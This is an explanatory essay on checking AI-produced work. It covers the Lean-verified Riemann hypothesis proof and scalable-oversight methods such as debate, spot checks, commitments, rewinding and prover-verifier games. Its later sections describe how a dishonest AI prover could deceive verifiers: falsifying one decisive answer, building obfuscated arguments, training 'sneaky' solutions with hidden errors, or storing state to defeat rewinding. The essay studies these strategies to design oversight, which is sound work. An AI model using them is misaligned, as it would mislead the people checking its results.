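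All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists these in its instructions for comparator. *Propext* makes two statements equal if each implies the other. *Quot.sound* lets a proof group related objects together and treat them as equal. *Classical.choice* lets a proof pick an element from anything that isn't empty. Because the theorems depend on no other axioms, their proofs can't contain an unfinished step, rely on native evaluation, or use an axiom that simply assumes the hypothesis.

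The last question was whether the proof exploited a bug. Some of the code skips checks that Lean's front end normally makes, so only the kernels stood between a bad step and acceptance. Volunteers ran several kernels on a plain-data export of the proof. These were the results on 22 November, with the running times that HeadTopics and Xataka give:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | accepted the full export | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
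| nanoda | accepted the full export | 27 minutes 42 seconds, with 80 threads |
| con-ron | accepted the full export | – |
| lean4lean | accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps | – |
| Lean's official kernel | accepted every file separately, with a run on the full export still in progress | many hours for the full export |

The Lean and Mathlib communities had announced their "full confidence" in the proof a day earlier. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

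According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Two kernels did accept the false Collatz disproof in July, but such a coincidence is unlikely because con-leche and con-ron come with correctness proofs. The user still has to trust the export and comparison tools, the hardware and Lean's logic.

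### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before AI models could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand map fragments, which a computer spent over a thousand hours checking.

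In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changed the meaning of "proof". A traditional proof is *surveyable*: a person can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon. Simon's early proofs are easy to follow, but his later ones are too long for anyone else to follow, and eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people may have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon.

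Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need a proof to be surveyable in order to check it, but that an unsurveyable proof can still be a proof. On this view, a better way of checking can replace reading.

Lean also changes whom people have to trust. The Martians had to trust Simon, who found the proofs, but a user of Lean doesn't have to trust the prover at all. Tymoczko was right that belief in a machine-checked theorem depends partly on experience with machines, but belief in an ordinary proof also depends on experience with human readers, who can miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and its mistake went unnoticed until Percy Heawood found it 11 years later.

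Referees may also fail to reach a verdict. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka reports that twelve referees spent four years on it and were only "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then organised a machine check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

Human checking gets less reliable as proofs get longer. A reader who misjudged one lemma in 100,000 would get about eight of Alpöge's 819,000 wrong. A kernel applies the same rules to every lemma, so a machine check is much better evidence that a long argument has no hidden gaps than a human reading is. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in the system now called Rocq, covering both the computer calculations and the mathematics around them.

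### Proof as a social process

In a 1979 critique of attempts to prove programs correct, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process. People read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use its result in other work, which tends to expose mistakes. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into a verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "verified". Nobody would want to read that proof, so the social process would never begin.

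They also thought formal proofs were mostly imaginary. Bernstein quotes their comment that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will". That prediction looks much less plausible now. Leonardo de Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem and that AI later did it in 11 days.

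The argument about social processes has held up better. Many people examined Alpöge's release together, but they looked at the statement, the build and the checkers, and left the proof's reasoning to the kernels. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) defends this division of labour, which suits the Riemann hypothesis particularly well because its formal statement fits on one line. This kind of scrutiny is enough to decide whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't give mathematicians the simpler proofs and new connections that come from reading a proof.

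### Understanding, reuse and repair

Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true", said James Maynard of Oxford, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. William Thurston saw the dispute over the four-colour theorem similarly in 1994. He thought people had little doubt that the theorem was true but wanted a proof they could understand.

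Alpöge's note gives only a rough idea of why the proof works. It builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method needs polynomials that equal zero "many times over" at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating this with a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn certain highly symmetric functions into others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts in the field couldn't make sense of this outline, and one said the Lean code was the only reason to take the note seriously.

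People may still come to understand the proof. On 6 October OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the argument, which combines well-known ideas in a surprising way. That result came with a paper, though. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains some of the methods used for the full hypothesis, and Alpöge expects others to simplify that proof greatly.

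Formalising a proof can help people understand it. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't certain of the argument. He later said the work had taught him why the proof worked. But people wrote most of the Lean code and discussed it with him as they went, while Claude helped produce millions of lines without comments.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer need that assumption. Other Lean projects can cite the theorem directly, as the derivation of Robin's inequality did. AI agents can also build on formal libraries that few people will ever read in full. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the company's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages,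 into some 16 million lines of checked code as a foundation for later proofs.

Knowing that the proof is correct isn't enough to reuse its method. A number theorist who wants to extend the argument to a wider family of L-functions has to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions, and the kernels' acceptance of the proof doesn't show that.

A proof is also easier to repair when people understand it. When someone finds a mistake in a familiar argument, specialists can often see whether the main idea still works. If a new kernel rejected one of Alpöge's lemmas, nobody could yet tell from the ideas alone whether the rest of the proof still held. An AI model might well find a replacement, and the checkers could confirm it, but people would again learn only that the proof was valid.

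### Who answers for the proof?

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. His objection is about a mathematician's responsibilities, so running a checker again could not answer it.

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, asks them to disclose their use of AI and holds that credit and responsibility belong to people. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally meant having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions. The checkers have reduced the need for someone to vouch for each step of this proof, but nobody can yet answer questions about the whole argument.

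Mathematicians disagree about how to divide the credit. Tim Gowers argued that no human should receive credit for an earlier solution that OpenAI's model found, even though the solution used difficult mathematics that people had developed. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission and to disclose how much of it they understand.

Some mathematicians already treat a Lean check as a condition for announcing a result. In September Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations because its verification hadn't finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026). De Moura says that when people write to Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first. De Moura also says that Scholze has vowed never to use AI.

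A readable proof can stay in doubt longer than an unreadable one. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft also became public by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it was credible and had no major gaps. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

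The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as an open problem on 24 November. Under its rules, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Alpöge plans to give talks and produce a proper write-up.

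## What if the right answer depends on human judgement or outside facts?

A proof checker needs only the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to decide whether a given proof of it is valid. Many tasks that people give to AI models can't be checked from their statement alone. If a company asks a model to review a long contract, whether a liability clause is acceptable depends on what a competent lawyer would say, and no set of axioms settles that. A summary of medical research is correct only if it agrees with the studies, which aren't part of the question.

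Theorists treat such a task as a computation that can query an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings it cannot inspect. In the contract review, the oracle is a lawyer who answers questions such as "Is this clause acceptable?", and a program decides what to ask and how to combine the answers. In the research summary, it is the database of studies. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give two more examples: a physician who judges whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a laboratory test that measures a property of a new molecule.

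An oracle, such as a human judge, gives some tasks a specification that they otherwise lack. Nobody can define a good sonnet, but "a sonnet that this judge would call good" has a definite meaning if the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. The drawback is that the oracle's answers count as right by definition, so an accepted proof shows that the result follows from those answers, not that they are right. Someone also has to write down the procedure that combines the answers. Chen and colleagues list the case where nobody can describe how to do the task as an open problem.

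### Why IP = PSPACE does not carry over

A proof system *relativizes* if it still works when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that results about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have.

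Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't hold relative to every oracle. His protocol extends sum-check, which ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. The verifier can do this because it has the formula that defines the polynomial, but an oracle doesn't provide such a formula.

The difficulty appears even with two clauses, numbered 0 and 1. Let a and b be the lawyer's answers about them, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". The simplest polynomial that agrees with both answers is a(1 − x) + bx, and its value at x = 10 is 10b − 9a. The lawyer can't give this value because there is no clause 10, so the verifier has to ask about both clauses to compute it. With 2^n clauses, the value at a random point almost always depends on all 2^n answers.

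No protocol can solve this for every oracle. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that if an oracle's answers are random, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. Guan and colleagues note that the two classes are equal again if the oracle also gives the values of a suitable polynomial at points like x = 10.

### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that when an oracle's answers are random, no proof system can cover every computation with a verifier that makes far fewer oracle queries than the computation does. The limit applies to both interactive proofs and arguments, so more rounds of interaction or the use of cryptography would not remove it.

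A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose a computation asks 100,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even or odd. Changing any one answer changes the result. A lying prover can proceed as follows:

1. It picks one of the questions at random and pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer.
2. It then does exactly what an honest prover would do if that were the real answer.

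The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle the question with the false answer. If it asks 1,000 questions, it has at most a 1% chance of detecting the lie. The prover's messages don't help the verifier choose which questions to ask, because an honest prover would send the same messages if the false answer were true.

A contract review can have the same weakness. If the question is whether every clause is acceptable, one bad clause among thousands makes the answer no. Any efficient method therefore needs an extra assumption about the provers, the computation or the oracle.

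### Debate between two provers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding a second prover. Two AI models each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one wins. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Counting prime numbers illustrates the idea, and the same method works for a contract. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses. Alice claims that 37 are unacceptable, and Bob disagrees.

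1. Alice says how many unacceptable clauses are in each half, for example 20 and 17. The judge checks that the numbers add up to 37.
2. Bob says which half she has miscounted.
3. Alice divides that half in two and gives a number for each part, and so on.

After ten rounds one clause is left, and the lawyer judges it. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two numbers is wrong in every round, so Bob can always lead the debate to a clause she has misjudged. If she is right about every clause, Bob has no false number to point to.

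One human judgement therefore settles a question that depends on all 1,024 clauses. Debate could settle the even-or-odd question in the same way. Irving and colleagues show that debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result relativizes, because the debaters only need the oracle's ordinary answers.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, debate also relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful. If Alice and Bob both miss a bad clause because they share a blind spot, or both benefit from hiding it, neither will challenge it.

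Debate is also mainly a method for training models. Irving and colleagues say that after training, users can take a model's opening answer without running the debate. They then have no proof of that answer, only a reason to expect the model to be honest.

### Arguments whose flaw is too hard to find

The assumption of unlimited computing power is unrealistic for AI models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgements is constant, so a person might judge only a few sentences of a contract, however long it is. The paper also extends the method to judges whose answers vary at random, with the main theorem of that part checked in Lean.

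The debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a programmer document every piece of code so fully that the documentation answers any plausible criticism.

Debates that examine one part at a time, like the one about the 1,024 clauses, avoid this work. But they are vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps so that nobody can tell which one is false. Beth Barnes described this weakness in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

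Suppose Alice claims that a very large number N is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob runs a fast test and learns that N isn't prime, so he knows that at least one range contains a factor. But he would have to find a factor to say which one, and that may take far more computing power than he has. If the rules require him to point to a false step, he loses even though he is right.

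In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob instead gives the probability that each step is true. Alice then chooses a step and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, Bob could give each range about one chance in a million of containing a factor, so the expected number of factors is about one. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't identify a clearly wrong probability, and she loses. If she does know, correcting Bob's estimate for that range would expose her false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

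The tradeoff is that the protocol may reject some correct arguments. Suppose N is prime, and Alice gives the same argument to a dishonest Bob. He can again give each range one chance in a million of containing a factor. Each estimate is almost right, so Alice has no large error to attack, but together they make her conclusion look doubtful. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of their steps change slightly.

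Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can leave the user without a correct answer but shouldn't lead to a false one. An early version of the work defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

### Spot checks with a single prover

Chen and colleagues avoid the need for an honest opponent by requiring the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover then has to falsify more than that fraction to get a false result accepted, and the verifier can look for false answers by checking a random sample.

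Suppose a model reports 100,000 human judgements and has falsified more than 1% of them. Each random check misses the false ones with a probability of at most 0.99, so k checks all miss with a probability of at most 0.99^k. For this to be 1% or less, k must be at least

ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

or about 460 checks. If each judgement takes a lawyer five minutes, that is about 38 hours of work, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all 100,000. The number of checks depends on the share of false answers, not on the total, so 460 would also be enough for 100 million judgements.

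If the prover falsifies only one of the 100,000 judgements, 460 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. A 99% chance would require 99,000 checks. The method therefore needs robustness, because if that one judgement decides the result, the prover will almost always get away with the lie.

### Why the prover has to commit first

Spot checks work only if the prover fixes its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give true answers where the verifier checks and use false ones everywhere else. The prover could fix its answers by sending the complete list in advance, but then the verifier would have to read the list and repeat the computation with it.

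Chen and colleagues solve this with the hashing method from Kilian's arguments, which keeps the prover from changing its list afterwards:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short hash of the list, called a *commitment*.
2. It gives a short argument that it knows a list matching the commitment, and that the computation produces the claimed result when it uses the answers in that list.
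3. The verifier picks 2/ε random places in the list, and the prover reveals the entries there.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

The second step ensures that the prover combined the answers correctly, so the prover can reach a false result only by using false answers. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that all the checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. The verifier can reduce that chance by making more checks.

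### What the protocols cost

The table shows how the verifier's work grows in the four protocols Chen and colleagues describe, omitting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on cryptographic strength. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions the computation asks, and D is the number of layers in the circuit. Some questions depend on earlier answers, and d is the number of levels of such questions. In the first two rows, the soundness error is 2^−σ.

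| Computation | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust, with all questions independent of earlier answers | every prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
| robust, with questions that may depend on earlier answers | every prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| the same, with a hash commitment | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| any, with a low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | n | 1 |

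The protocols in the first two rows use no cryptography. When questions depend on earlier answers, the prover commits by sending checksums, which must be long enough to tell apart any two lists that are close to the true one. The verifier asks few questions, but its running time still grows with the size of the task because of the term εℓD. The hash commitment removes that term, but soundness then fails if the prover can break the hash function.

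The last row requires an oracle that also gives the values of a low-degree polynomial at points between and beyond its real entries, rather than a robust computation. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding its questions and another encoding the answers. As in sum-check, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at very few points, so a single query at a random point will almost certainly expose even one false answer.

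Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but somebody has to compute its values. As the example with two clauses showed, a value outside the real entries can depend on every answer. A company that runs a database could compute these values, but a lawyer couldn't.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptographic commitment with control over the machine that runs the model. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model after it has computed its list of answers, queries one entry, and restores the snapshot before querying the next. The model can't adapt an answer to the other queries because it has no memory of them. The method works even if the model has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

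The protocol was tested with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier takes only six pixels of a handwritten digit and judges whether they fit a given number. The computation takes a majority vote over up to 2^26 (about 67 million) of these six-pixel views. The verifier typically needed about 76 queries to reach a soundness error of 2^−40. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

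This test used a very robust task. A verifier that spot-checks answers with 76 queries can reach such a small error only if roughly 30% of the answers must be false to make the result false. If 1% were enough, the verifier would need about 2,800 queries.

### Signed answers

Another solution is for the oracle to sign its answers. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the lawyer signs each judgement together with the question, the prover can give a short argument that it used only signed answers and combined them correctly. The verifier doesn't have to ask the lawyer anything, and the prover can't falsify even one decisive answer.

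Goldwasser and Kalai developed such a system in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), and Chiesa and colleagues developed one independently. The user has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. The argument itself also relies on cryptography.

Signed answers also allow a certificate that anyone can check later without contacting the oracle. Spot checks are less suitable for this because if the public can work out which answers the verifier will check, the prover can too, and it can falsify the others. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that this obstacle exists even for a simple majority vote, when the public verifier uses no randomness, asks few questions and has only a short set of public parameters. In their system for robust computations, the verifier keeps a secret key that hides the places it will check.

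A spot check can also reveal confidential data. To ask a laboratory whether a molecule binds to its target, the verifier has to know the molecule's structure, which may be a trade secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no proof system can keep such data private for every oracle computation, even if the verifier is allowed to do as much work as the computation itself. A proof system can keep the data private if the oracle signs its answers.

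### How often are real tasks robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. This argument is convincing for votes, averages and other results that combine many similar judgements, but less so for a contract review, where one bad clause can cost the company a lot of money and a lawyer's warning about it is meaningful.

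Robustness also depends on the facts of the case. Suppose the question is whether at least 95% of 100,000 clauses are acceptable. If the true figure is 90%, a lying prover has to falsify 5% of the judgements, and about 90 checks have a 99% chance of finding a false one. If the true figure is 94.99%, the prover has to falsify only ten judgements, and 90 checks will almost certainly miss them. The true figure isn't known in advance, and the protocol doesn't test whether the assumed ε is right.

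Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works well when a result depends on only a few questions, but it doesn't help with a long list in which every item matters. If three lawyers judge each of 100,000 clauses, a prover can hide one bad clause by falsifying two of the 300,000 answers. That is one answer in 150,000, a smaller share than the one in 100,000 it would need to falsify if a single lawyer judged each clause. The extra lawyers protect against their colleagues' occasional mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify.

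Nobody has measured how many real tasks are robust enough, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. In a literature summary, robustness may vary from sentence to sentence. The claim that most of 200 trials found a benefit can still be true if a few trials were misread, but a single misread trial could make it false that no trial reported a death.

When a task isn't robust, a spot check can still support a weaker claim. If 460 random checks of the contract find no errors, the prover has probably falsified no more than 1% of the judgements, but that could still mean up to 1,000 bad clauses. A company that knows which clauses carry the most risk, such as those on liability, can have a lawyer read all of them and use spot checks for the rest.

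## What changes when the verifier is a trained model or a person?

In the protocols of the previous section, a lawyer or a database supplies individual facts, but a program still decides whether to accept the answer. Many tasks have no such program. If a company describes in English what some Python code should do, nobody can write a procedure that reliably checks whether the code fits the description. A second model trained on good and bad examples may judge this fairly well, and so may an experienced programmer.

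When the verifier is a trained model or a person, the user loses the guarantee that it is sound against every possible prover. A hand-written verifier comes with a proof that a wrong answer passes with probability at most s. A neural network usually has no such proof, so researchers let some provers attack it and count how often a wrong answer passes. If the best attack succeeds 5% of the time, s is at least 5%, but it could be as high as 100%, because an untried attack might always work. The bound b − s on a model's accuracy needs an upper limit on s, which a measured error rate doesn't provide.

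Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, therefore use a narrower definition of soundness, in which the verifier only has to reject wrong solutions from provers of the same model class as the honest prover. They cannot measure even this fully, so they test a limited set of attacks. Completeness is also a measured rate, because a trained verifier sometimes rejects a correct and well-argued solution.

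### Prover-verifier games

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training the verifier and the prover together, as opponents in a game about yes-or-no questions. The prover sends a message about the question. The verifier, which is weaker or sees less of the input, reads the message and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss:

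- The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer.
- The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the correct answer is.

When the correct answer is "yes", both networks do better if the prover sends a convincing proof. When it is "no", the prover does better by deceiving the verifier. Ideally, the verifier learns to rely only on messages it can check.

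In this game, a strategy is a full set of network weights, which fixes how the network responds to every question. At an equilibrium, neither network can reduce its loss by changing its strategy, given the order in which they choose. Anil and colleagues wanted every equilibrium to be a valid proof system, with a complete and sound verifier. They found that this depends on who chooses first and on when the question becomes known:

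| Order of events | What can happen at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the question before it chooses a strategy | It can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and check nothing |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Both choose at once, then the question appears | A valid proof system is one equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores a useless prover |
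| The verifier chooses first, before the question appears | Every equilibrium is a valid proof system |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier will learn to give "yes" a probability of 99% when it is correct and 1% when it isn't. With natural logarithms, the prover's average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover always sends the same message, a verifier that can't solve the problem alone can only give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer.

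If the verifier chooses its rule first, the prover can't influence that rule. A sound verifier rejects every false claim, so the prover can reduce its loss only by giving valid proofs of true claims. The classical theory uses the same order, where the prover knows the verifier's procedure in advance.

These results assume that the networks can represent a sound and complete verifier, and they describe equilibria that training may not reach. Anil and colleagues therefore tested trained verifiers. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 picture contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to look at that location.

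High accuracy during training isn't good evidence of soundness, because the verifier may have learned to recognise a pattern in the prover's messages that tends to accompany false claims. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier, then trained the prover further and used an optimiser to search for deceptive messages. The verifier accepted no false claims from the retrained prover and almost none supported by the optimised messages. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted every false claim. The researchers caution that there may still be false proofs that are hard to find.

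### The cost of legibility

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried a version of the game with language models from the GPT-4 family, on school-level maths problems with known answers. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds.
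2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, training rewarded correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it rewarded incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The errors became harder to spot as training went on. One sneaky solution from late in training calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet of wall if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough, but the surrounding steps all look sensible.

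The verifier also became harder to fool. After the first round, newly trained attackers failed to fool verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, though a longer or better attack might still succeed. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fifth round. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing an early verifier, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

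When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier was too weak to check the solutions, and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They say poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

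They then tested whether solutions written for a small model were easier for people to check. Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. A prover trained only to get correct answers wrote longer solutions that eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they judged the original model's, though it solved many more problems.

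The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. This loss in accuracy is called the *legibility tax*.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026. They first trained a *solver* only to be correct. A *translator* then rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, and training rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator argued for wrong answers.

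If the verifier chooses first, a set of strategies is provably an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. This theorem doesn't require the solver to be right. If the solver is wrong, the translator presents the wrong answer and a sound verifier rejects it.

| System | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
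| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed. The comparison may understate how well the ordinary game can do, because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the game's low score.

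The experiment used small, older models and included no tests with people, so it shows that translation can preserve accuracy but not how much easier the result is to check. The translator also presents the solver's mistakes in a more orderly form. About 43% of its explanations supported a wrong answer, and the user depends on the verifier to catch them.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games, the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also let a trained verifier ask questions, and compared several protocols:

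| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Questions it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, competing | one message | MA (like NP, but the verifier may use randomness) |
| Debate | 2, competing | several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, questioned separately | several rounds | NEXP (certificates may be exponentially long) |

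In mnip, the provers can't communicate while the verifier questions them, so it can compare their answers. Two further versions penalize the prover for revealing more than the answer.

In the main theorem for nip, the verifier's worst-case errors determine both models' losses. Let w₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any input whose correct answer is "yes", and w₀ the same for "no". The verifier's loss is w₁ + w₀, and the prover's is w₁ − w₀. If the task has a valid proof system, then a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first.

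Ordinary training reduces the average error instead. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a low average error is enough only under extra conditions, which many tasks may not meet.

"Neural Interactive Proofs" tested the protocols on two tasks. In the first, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. With the nip protocol, the verifier learned to do this almost perfectly. Because nip lets it ask questions, it could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Interaction helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone.

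The second task was to decide whether a Python program met a description in English. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The nip and mnip protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers trained the verifier alone, because its accuracy rose sharply when they changed the training method.

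Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each case ten times to find programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols left fewer such programs than the verifier working alone, and mnip left the fewest, but none eliminated them. They warn that the strong results from complexity theory do not carry over to these trained systems, and that nobody should treat the method as a guarantee of safety.

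### Deliberation between fixed models

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used existing models without further training. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changes it.

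On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 was the prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was the verifier. They settled on an unchanged answer for 43% of the questions, and 97.6% of those answers were correct, compared with 62.8% of the rest. The verdict therefore helped predict whether an answer was correct, although the protocol gives no formal guarantee.

A simpler method did about as well with another model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and those answers were 91.5% correct. Deliberation with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as a strict verifier covered 65% of the questions with 89.9% accuracy, using about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods catch partly different errors. In a comparison of Sonnet's results, answers that passed both tests were 96.3% correct.

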